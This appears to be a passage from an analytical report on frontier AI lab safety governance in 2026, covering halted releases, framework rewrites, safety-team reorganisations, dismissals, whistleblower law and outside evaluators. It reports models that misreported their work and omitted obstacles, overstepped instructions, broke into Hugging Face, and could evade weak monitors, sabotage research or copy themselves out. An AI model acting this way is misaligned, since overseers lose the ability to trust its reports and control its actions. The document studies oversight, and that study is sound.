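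A model that misreports its work and oversteps its instructions is also a bad product. OpenAI expected its next models to be more capable, so skipping this one may have cost it only a few weeks of sales. A model that customers love but that mainly endangers other people would be a harder case. OpenAI's disclosures about GPT-6.1 Astra don't show what the company would do in that case.

According to the news reports, researchers raised the concerns, but the reports don't name who made the final decision. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, that would have been Altman or someone he designated. The objections reached an executive who was willing to act on them, but it is still unknown whether the Safety Advisory Group could have prevailed against an unwilling one. An assessor should ask for the group's written recommendation and check its date against the launch plan.

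It is also unclear which rule the model broke. The 2025 framework sets no thresholds for honesty or for doing only what is authorised, though both affect whether safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. Jain referred to a very high bar for safety and alignment, and outsiders would need to see that standard in writing to know whether OpenAI applies it consistently.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative welcomed the decision to halt. But he wanted a way to find out how the company made it, and independent oversight so that such decisions don't depend on a voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily remove the problem.

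His warning is relevant to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. OpenAI reported that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, though, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions in Codex that substantially reduced these omissions. The halted model's worst fault had also been inaccurate reporting of its own actions, so an assessor would want to compare all three models on the same honesty tests.

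### Mythos, and delays that governments caused

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations, which were to use it to find and fix flaws in their software. The company cited a leap in the model's hacking ability. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company had been "deliberately more conservative" with the June release.

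Anthropic thus gave up about two months of general sales of its best model. The danger seems to have been real. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence and found a genuine jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, though it was less clear how much better it was at finding them.

Anthropic could have had other motives for holding Mythos back. A company short of computing power might start with a few large customers, and a model too dangerous to sell gets a lot of publicity. Internal documents from before the decision could largely settle the matter. Without them, the decision is decent evidence that Anthropic will hold a model back, but it doesn't show whether anyone there could have forced the company to.

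An assessor who counts delays should leave out OpenAI's staggered release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because it is not evidence about the company's own safety function. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that the company first offered the model only to customers the US government had cleared, because the Trump administration had asked it to. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of government access process to become the "long-term default". By OpenAI's own tests, Sol had not reached the Critical threshold. It found the beginnings of attacks on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but did not produce a working one.

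Earlier that month the Commerce Department had imposed export controls that required Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its top models. Anthropic disputed the order but took the models offline. The government's ability to take a model off the market is an important difference from 2008, when the New York Fed and the SEC had staff inside Lehman but stopped nothing. But critics told Fortune that the administration was acting without consistent rules. A company can hardly prepare for a test when nobody has published the criteria, and the next administration might not apply it.

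### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic used to promise to pause training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. In February 2026 it removed that commitment from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Axios quotes the company's stated reason, which was that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards.

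This argument depends on how much a careful lab's presence reduces risk elsewhere. Suppose a careless lab's model adds 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and a careful lab's model adds half a point. The total is 2.5 points if both labs release and 2 if the careful lab pauses. Pausing therefore lowers the risk unless the careful lab's presence makes the rest of the world safer by more than half a point. It might do so by producing better defences or safety research, or by influencing regulation. Whether the reduction is large enough is the main point in dispute, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing that its presence helps.

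Critics can also object that competition was foreseeable when the lab promised to pause. Such a promise matters most when pausing would put the lab at a disadvantage because its competitors continue. If competition is a good enough reason to drop the promise, it is hard to think of a situation in which the lab would have kept it.

Lehman had a similar reason when it stopped enforcing its limit on single loans in late 2006, because it was losing deals to other banks. But a bank that made a reckless loan bore most of the loss itself, so Lehman was safer staying out, whereas an AI lab that holds back is still exposed to the harm if another lab releases a dangerous model. Competition is therefore a better excuse for an AI lab than it was for Lehman, but a lab can use it at any time.

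Anthropic's later actions partly support its explanation. It restricted Mythos two months later, although it had made no promise that required this, and in June it called for a global pause in AI development. That fits a company that objects to pausing on its own. It would still help to know how much Anthropic's staff knew about Mythos's abilities in February. If early tests had already shown that the next model might trigger the old rule, the change would look much more like one of Lehman's increases.

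OpenAI has a narrower exception of the same kind. Its 2025 framework allows it to lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must rigorously confirm this, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, publicly announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. This is much better than an unexplained exception because outsiders would at least learn that OpenAI had used this one, but OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met.

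### OpenAI's changing framework

Before April 2025, OpenAI's policy was not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). The new policy allows the release of models rated "High" if they have sufficient safeguards. On its face, this looks like a bank raising its risk limit until its positions fall within it.

The comparison is only partly fair, because OpenAI changed how it measured risk as well as the level it would accept. Under the old rule, it measured a model's risk by repeating the capability tests with safeguards in place. OpenAI called that method flawed and replaced it with a separate assessment of each safeguard. A dangerous model with strong protections could in principle have passed under either version.

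Lehman also changed its formula when it raised its limit, but Valukas's advisers could recalculate the result under the old assumptions and give the difference in dollars. Nobody can do the same for Astra, because its score under the old rule would depend on tests that OpenAI no longer uses for this purpose.

In the same revision, OpenAI moved persuasion, such as the use of AI for political manipulation, out of the framework and into its general usage policies. It also gave less priority to safety drills and more to continuous attempts to break its own safeguards. Both changes may be sensible, but an assessor should ask who is now responsible for persuasion and what that person can stop.

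In August 2026 OpenAI began another rewrite of its safety rules. The timing looks bad, because the company announced the rewrite 11 days after finding that Astra might be Critical. Lehman similarly raised its risk limits just after exceeding them.

OpenAI also had a strong and innocent reason to change its rules, even on an inconvenient date, because they had left its most dangerous model unmonitored. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

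Whether a change loosens or tightens the rules is often more informative than when it was made. Lehman's increases to its risk limits let the firm hold more risk, but OpenAI's 2026 changes have so far mostly tightened its rules. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so some training runs that would have been acceptable in June no longer are. An assessor can test any revision by listing what the lab could do before and after it. If the revision allows anything new, the lab needs to explain why that is safe.

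Outsiders can at least compare an AI lab's old and new rules, because SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Lehman's risk limits were internal, and most people learned that the bank had raised them when the Valukas report came out in 2010.

On the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also published early guidelines for continuing large training runs. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any large reinforcement learning run. This documentation would be based on the safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, which other dangerous industries already use. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework to make the practice official.

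The first thing to check when that framework appears is who can reject the documentation. If the chief executive can still accept any remaining risk without the Safety Advisory Group, a run could continue even after the group found the run's safety case unconvincing.

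## Checking the independence of an AI lab's safety staff

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise the chief executive, so it depends on people willing to bring bad news to their boss. To judge whether a lab's safety staff can do that, an assessor needs to know whom they report to, who sets their pay and equity, whether they received the resources the company promised, and what happened to colleagues who objected.

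A good way to use the organisation chart is to pick one person who tests a model and one who trains it, then follow both reporting lines up to the first manager they share. That manager settles their disputes. If it is the chief executive, an argument has to pass through several people first and will probably leave emails that a director can read later. If it is a research manager two levels up, that manager may settle the same argument in a ten-minute conversation. The decision may be a good one, but the board won't know that anyone disagreed.

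When reviewing pay, the assessor should check the agreements staff sign when they leave as well as bonuses and appraisals, because fear of losing equity can keep former staff quiet. OpenAI used to tell some departing employees that they had to sign a promise not to criticise the company to keep equity they had already earned. In May 2024 it told former staff that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity, would not do so, and would not enforce those promises.

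OpenAI has been preparing to list its shares. Listed US companies must publish the pay of their top executives, so outsiders could then see whether the head of safety is among them. Ellul and Yerramilli measured the standing of banks' risk officers in roughly this way.

Computing power is usually the scarce resource for an AI safety team, because its experiments compete with research and products for the same chips. A monthly record of how much computing time the team asked for and how much it got is therefore more informative than a budget on paper.

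### The promised fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and publicly pledged 20% of its computing power to the team. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) quotes Leike's complaint that his team was "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

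Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI broke the pledge without figures for what the team asked for and received. The company had promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, over four years. If it had 100 units then and 400 units two years later, the pledge would still be for 20 units, or 5% of the new total. OpenAI could also have given the team very little in the first ten months and argued that most of the share would come later. Leike's account is still good evidence that the team had less computing power than it needed, since he was making the requests.

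In October 2024 OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had studied how prepared the company and the world were for much more capable AI. The team's head, Miles Brundage, left the company.

### The reorganisations of 2026

OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 and moved its seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's job had been to promote the company's stated mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, so its closure is weaker evidence about the testing of dangerous models than its name might suggest. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". He resigned in July, according to Gizmodo.

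Days later, news broke that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving too. He had held the post since 2024, and his work included the tests for dangerous capabilities. His departure followed a reorganisation that merged safety with research. The safety teams now answered to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who had the new title of vice president of research and safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Glaese reported to Mark Chen, the chief research officer (aidatumpoint, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*).

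In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The team assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself all reported to Jain.

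The two accounts differ less than the headlines did. Both describe senior people who are each responsible for one kind of danger, and the Financial Times did not report that the work had stopped. Whether these people count as a team is partly a matter of definition. An assessor needs to know who examines dangers that fall under more than one person's area, such as a model that hacks into a laboratory to order a pathogen. On OpenAI's account, that would be Jain, who also has to run the rest of safety. At the FAA, several offices each knew something about the 737 MAX's flight control software, but nobody combined what they knew.

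Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists more departures that summer, including Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year. But OpenAI was also changing its commercial leadership, and fast-growing companies reorganise often. Before reading much into the number of safety reorganisations, an assessor should count how often OpenAI reorganised its product teams over the same two years. If the rates were similar, the number proves little, though where the safety staff ended up would still matter.

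### Separate or embedded safety teams

A lab can embed its safety staff in the groups that build its models or keep them in a separate department. In a staff memo that WIRED saw, Chen linked OpenAI's merger to speed, writing that "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and that the time between releases had also shrunk.

Speed is a serious argument for embedding safety staff in training teams. Suppose a lab releases a model every six weeks and a separate review takes three. The reviewers see the model only when it is nearly finished, and can then either delay the launch or let it through. A safety researcher who sits with the training team can object to a bad reward in the first week, when changing it is very easy. Embedded staff also know which tests the model has been trained to pass. A review just before release comes too late to stop anything the model does during training.

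A separate safety team doesn't automatically get resources or attention. OpenAI's Superalignment team had its own name, famous leaders and a public pledge of computing power, but still ran short of it.

The case for separation is that people find it hard to refuse their own boss. An embedded researcher's manager may have promised a launch date, and the researcher may have helped design the safeguard they now have to evaluate. Enron moved Vince Kaminski's analysts into the trading business after complaints that they prevented deals. Boeing's authorized representatives knew the 737 MAX in detail but worked for managers who were responsible for delivering it. Both groups had the knowledge that embedding is supposed to provide, but their position made it hard to object.

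Those cases count against embedding reviewers under a boss who wants the deal. But separation alone was not enough at Enron, where the rest of the risk group stayed separate and still approved the deals. One event also counts in favor of OpenAI's merger. In September, two months after the merger, safety researchers objected to GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company cancelled the release.

The two arrangements can be combined. The US Navy's submarine programme has engineers in the shipyards, but a separate technical authority decides on exceptions. A lab could likewise embed its testers in research and give the power to refuse to a small outside group with its own appraisals. OpenAI has embedded testers, but its Safety Advisory Group, which resembles the separate group, has no veto. The merger therefore makes the views of Glaese and Chen more important than they would be if someone outside research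 could block a launch. Glaese's background in alignment is mildly reassuring, but her successor might not share it.

### A resignation over pace

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had worked at the company for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

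Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", and that this no longer works because failures get more dangerous as the models get more capable. His example was the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but thought the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power by using layers of backup and planning slowly, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and improving its live monitoring of models.

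Robinson complains less that OpenAI broke its rules than that following them didn't achieve their purpose, a problem known as means-ends decoupling. He wrote 12 safety reports, so he is in a good position to say whether the work behind them was careful, and he had little to gain by praising his colleagues. But his essay came out in the same week that OpenAI cancelled a launch, which is some evidence against the claim that the company always sprints. An assessor should ask him which of the 12 launches he would have delayed, and whether anyone proposed a delay in writing at the time.

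The nuclear comparison is also imperfect, because engineers had a fairly good idea of how a reactor can fail before they designed its backups, whereas AI researchers are still finding out how their models fail. Nuclear companies also inspected one another through INPO alongside a regulator that could close a plant. A lab that copied only the procedures would lack that pressure.

### Three dismissals

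Two days before Robinson's essay, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). On 9 October OpenAI called it a "breach of trust". The company said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It gave no further details.

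The researchers had by then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, each has a different story:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He has said that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR.
- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing material, and that board members and senior executives knew about the work.
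- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked for its removal. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

They deny leaking to the press. They also say people have spread rumours accusing them over a board-level memo that nobody at OpenAI ever raised with them.

A company investigating a security breach has good reasons to control what information gets out, and a safety researcher can break a confidentiality rule like anyone else. But OpenAI called its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues wrote that the rules for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". Dated documents could largely settle this dispute, so an assessor should ask for the policy in force on the day of each disputed message, and for any case in which someone outside the safety teams did something similar and kept their job. It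 would also help to know whether the board's Safety and Security Committee heard about the dismissals beforehand.

OpenAI has faced a similar accusation before. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, recounts a claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024. He said the company told him it had fired him instead of warning him because of a memo he had written about security. That is also one side's account. Two disputed cases don't establish a policy of retaliation, but they make it more important for OpenAI to show its reasons for firing someone to an independent party.

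Even justified dismissals can frighten the remaining staff. The three researchers asked OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess". This would take little effort and would be useful whichever side is right about the firings. An assessor can check whether OpenAI has done it.

### What departures can prove

Anthropic's best-known departure of 2026 was Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September and warned that AI could become too powerful for people to control. His letter drew more than 100 million views on X within days and helped bring three senators with very different views on AI behind the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he was due to testify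 to the New York City Council in October. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, had also published a letter when he left in February, and said he planned to study poetry.

Coxon's letter may be right about the danger, but it is weak evidence about whether Anthropic's safety staff can stop a release. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pre-training, the first large stage of building a model, and was not on the safety staff. He wrote mainly about the race between companies.

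Salib makes the most ambitious case for treating resignations as evidence. He argues that a researcher who believes AI could be catastrophic has strong reasons to stay at OpenAI, where in 2024 they would have had the best systems to study and the best chance of seeing danger coming. He infers that if such people leave anyway, staying must have become pointless. He rejects the possibility that the safety work had become unnecessary, because Leike and Sutskever could then have moved to equally prestigious work on making models more capable instead of resigning.

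The argument is weaker if another lab offers the same work. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, so he gave up his position but not his research. His move suggests he expected better conditions at Anthropic, which helps in comparing the two companies, but it doesn't show that either company's safety staff could stop a release.

Departure numbers can help when they are large enough. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, that only about 16 remained of some 30 people who had worked on the safety of future, much more capable AI. If 20% of staff normally leave each year, a group of 30 would lose six people in a year, so losing about 14 in several months is far more than ordinary turnover. But this was one critic's estimate, and Kokotajlo said he could not speak for everyone's reasons. People can also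 leave together for reasons that have little to do with safety, as when a popular manager joins a rival and hires the old team.

Employees who stay because their manager listened don't announce it publicly, so outsiders hear mostly from people who left angry or worried, and can't tell whether they speak for many colleagues or few. The 394 OpenAI employees who signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier are a better guide to opinion among those who stayed. However, Sam Altman has also backed a slowdown, so signing may not have taken much courage. An anonymous survey run by someone outside the company would be better still, if most of the staff answered it.

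A resignation statement is most useful when it contains facts an assessor can check. If a former employee names a launch, a test and the person who overruled the result, the assessor can ask the company for the documents. A statement like "I lost trust in the leadership" is a reason to start looking, but it contains no facts of this kind.

### What is known at the other labs

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches to its Responsible Scaling Officer, and a way to reach the board if the complaint was about that officer. It also ruled out agreements that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. The officer at the time, Jared Kaplan, was a co-founder and the chief science officer, so Anthropic had also given one senior person responsibility for both research and safety. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and an assessor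 should check whether the new version keeps these promises.

Less is public about the other labs. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework did not list the members of its internal councils, and Meta's did not explain where safety researchers stood relative to its senior decision-makers. xAI's protected staff who reported imminent threats to public safety to government agencies.

None of the four companies publishes the bonus rules for its safety staff, how much computing power they requested and received, or a record of their objections. OpenAI doesn't either, but outsiders know more about it, mainly because its employees have written letters and talked to reporters. If a lab's employees don't speak publicly, its safety staff may be content, afraid or very few in number.

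### Legal protection for people who report dangers

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and other labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of AI's dangers are not illegal. They wanted companies to let staff warn the public if internal channels failed. OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its board committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

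California's SB 53 partly protects the independence of safety staff. Since January 2026 it has barred frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and give directors a summary at least every quarter.

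SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so it probably wouldn't cover a pre-training researcher like Coxon. It protects reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with the power to act, but not to journalists or to an outside evaluator such as METR. Even if everything Korbak says is true, his conversations with METR would not in themselves have been protected reports. A broader California law covers all employees, but mainly when they report a suspected violation of the law.

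Federal protection is patchier. After Enron, Congress protected employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. That would help someone like Sherron Watkins, but not someone worried about a dangerous model that investors already know about. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act to protect people who report security weaknesses and dangers to the public as well as crimes. Employees should check whether it or a similar bill is in force before relying on it.

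European law is broader in that it can protect disclosures to the public. The EU's whistleblower directive, which was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026, can protect someone who goes to the press if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. British law protects reports of danger to someone's health or safety, even if no one has broken a law, and in exceptionally serious cases it can cover disclosures outside the company. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind in London may therefore have more freedom to warn the public than one at OpenAI in San Francisco.

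## Checking the outside assessors of AI labs

Outside assessors don't rely on an AI lab for promotion, so they can write things the lab's own safety staff may be afraid to write. They still need the lab to give them access, which matters most for embedded assessors, who work inside the company. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with METR in October 2026, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November.

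Anyone judging an outside check should ask:

- Who chose the assessor, and who pays?
- What may the assessor see?
- Who may cut or delay the report?
- Who can end the arrangement?
- What does the lab have to do after a bad finding?

### Who chooses and pays

Anthropic and OpenAI both picked their own assessors. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

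METR meets the financial part of that standard fairly well. It relies mainly on donations, takes no money from AI companies, and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. A lab in a dispute with METR could withdraw the free model access that METR relies on heavily, but it could not threaten METR's income as Enron could threaten Arthur Andersen's.

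Friendships are harder to regulate. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. This is a fair objection, but few people can assess frontier models, and many of them know each other.

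Anthropic's other assessors include SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has partnered with Anthropic since December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude, so it gains when Claude sells well. Of these relationships, Accenture's looks most like Andersen's with Enron, and a director should ask whether Accenture separates its evaluators from the people who sell Claude.

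One of OpenAI's assessors, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of AI models. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, is an investor in Goodfire. Goodfire therefore has little reason to flatter OpenAI, but OpenAI has reason to worry that its secrets could reach Anthropic.

### What the assessors may see

Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and internal tools, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

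METR had already been working inside Anthropic since August, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent more than eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

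The study led to a disagreement about one of Anthropic's capability thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. That case would have been very hard for an outsider to make without internal data.

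OpenAI's assessors have less access, although Sam Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but concludes that the November agreements do not meet Altman's commitment. Many safety researchers agreed, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

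Each of OpenAI's assessors works within an agreed scope. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to examine whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors during training, testing and internal use.

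On 4 December, less than three weeks after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits might leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users, or whether the safeguards would detect it if they did.

Outsiders could learn this because Apollo Research had negotiated the right to disclose it. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes these "meta-transparency" rights, which let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without them, a reader might mistake an inconclusive report for one that found no problems. Any outside assessor of a lab should have the same rights, which the lab can grant without revealing any secrets.

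OpenAI has a legitimate reason to limit access, since every additional login is one more that thieves could exploit. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But security is a better reason to limit copying data or taking it off the premises than to limit which questions an assessor may investigate.

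### Who may cut the report or end the work

| Arrangement | Who decides to publish | What the lab can cut | Whether the lab can delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic, on older terms | METR, but Anthropic had a veto | Any part | Yes, by using its veto |
| METR at Anthropic, on the terms announced in October | METR | Sensitive information in categories set beforehand | Unclear |
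| Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | The assessors | Confidential information | It can ask for a delay |

Anthropic decides what falls into its categories, so their wording matters more than the absence of a veto. A category such as "details of training methods" could cover half of a report on training.

A power to redact can also matter more in practice than a power to veto. Anthropic did not use its veto over METR's October review and cut nothing from it. But in November, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about the pace of research. For that study Anthropic could redact anything not already public, a wider power than the one it described in October.

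Anthropic said the cuts were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is believable, because competitors would want to know how a lab doubled its rate of progress. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that Anthropic had made cuts, and it added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it wrote that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other researchers can't check whether METR chose the right one.

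Either lab can also end its arrangement. Gyges objects that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it. OpenAI would not have to dismiss anyone, because its pilots with Transluce and Apollo will expire. If OpenAI renews an assessor's contract after a harsh report, that will be good evidence that it can tolerate criticism. But an assessor who hopes for renewal has a reason to be gentle, so a multi-year contract that the lab cannot end early would be better.

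### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models as they stood on 15 July. One section dealt with misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic considered eight ways this might lead to catastrophe. For example, a model might sabotage safety research, hide flaws in code to help later models, or copy itself out of the company's control.

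Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low because of recent incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It thought its arguments probably still supported the earlier rating.

Much of Anthropic's case rested on not having seen anything worse. It reasoned that a badly misaligned model would probably try something harmful more than once and that monitoring would probably catch at least one attempt, yet it had caught nothing catastrophic. The strength of this argument depends on how good the monitoring is. If a model makes 20 attempts and the monitors have a 20% chance of catching each one, the chance that they miss all 20 is about 1%. If the chance of catching each attempt is 2%, they will miss all 20 about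 67% of the time, and a clean record is very weak evidence of safety. A model that had learned what the monitors overlook would be even harder to catch.

METR reviewed Anthropic's claim on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But they based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

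Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have put too much trust in Anthropic's clean record.

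Other work by METR supports this. In March one of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result.

METR agreed with Anthropic about the models of July 2026, and that judgement will become outdated as models improve. A lab that quoted only the word "low" would mislead its readers.

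### What a critical finding proves

A purely ceremonial check would probably not have produced this review. Anthropic could have stopped it or cut the harshest sentences. After hearing the company's comments, METR made only minor changes and kept all its conclusions. Arthur Andersen, by contrast, apparently kept its partners' worst doubts about Enron to itself.

The evidence would be stronger if METR had disagreed with Anthropic about the level of risk. A finding that the risk is low but the argument for it is poor embarrasses a company without threatening a launch. Nobody yet knows whether Anthropic would let a reviewer publish a finding of high risk in the week before a release, or whether METR's staff would find that as easy to write as a criticism of the argument.

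The review also did not stop anything. It appeared nearly 14 weeks after the date it covered, by which time METR had published its evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. No known rule required Anthropic to hold back a model until it had better monitoring or a better argument.

METR has had some influence on what Anthropic writes. It reviewed part of the company's previous risk report in May, then issued an updated review because it expected Anthropic to change the public text (METR (2026)). A company gives up much less by correcting a document than by delaying a product. A director who wants to know whether METR can achieve more should ask for a list of its criticisms with Anthropic's written answer to each, then check whether the same criticisms appear in METR's next review.

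### The comparison with bank examiners

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators in September and cited the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. Anthropic repeated the comparison in October. Before 2008, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve kept teams of examiners at the largest US banks. These examiners could read internal reports, and their agencies could fine a bank, remove its executives or order it to stop a practice.

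In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision of banks. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* described a staff that was afraid to contradict its bosses and too deferential to the banks. Examiners needed a bank's cooperation to get information, so they avoided confrontation, and they did not follow up forcefully on the problems they found.

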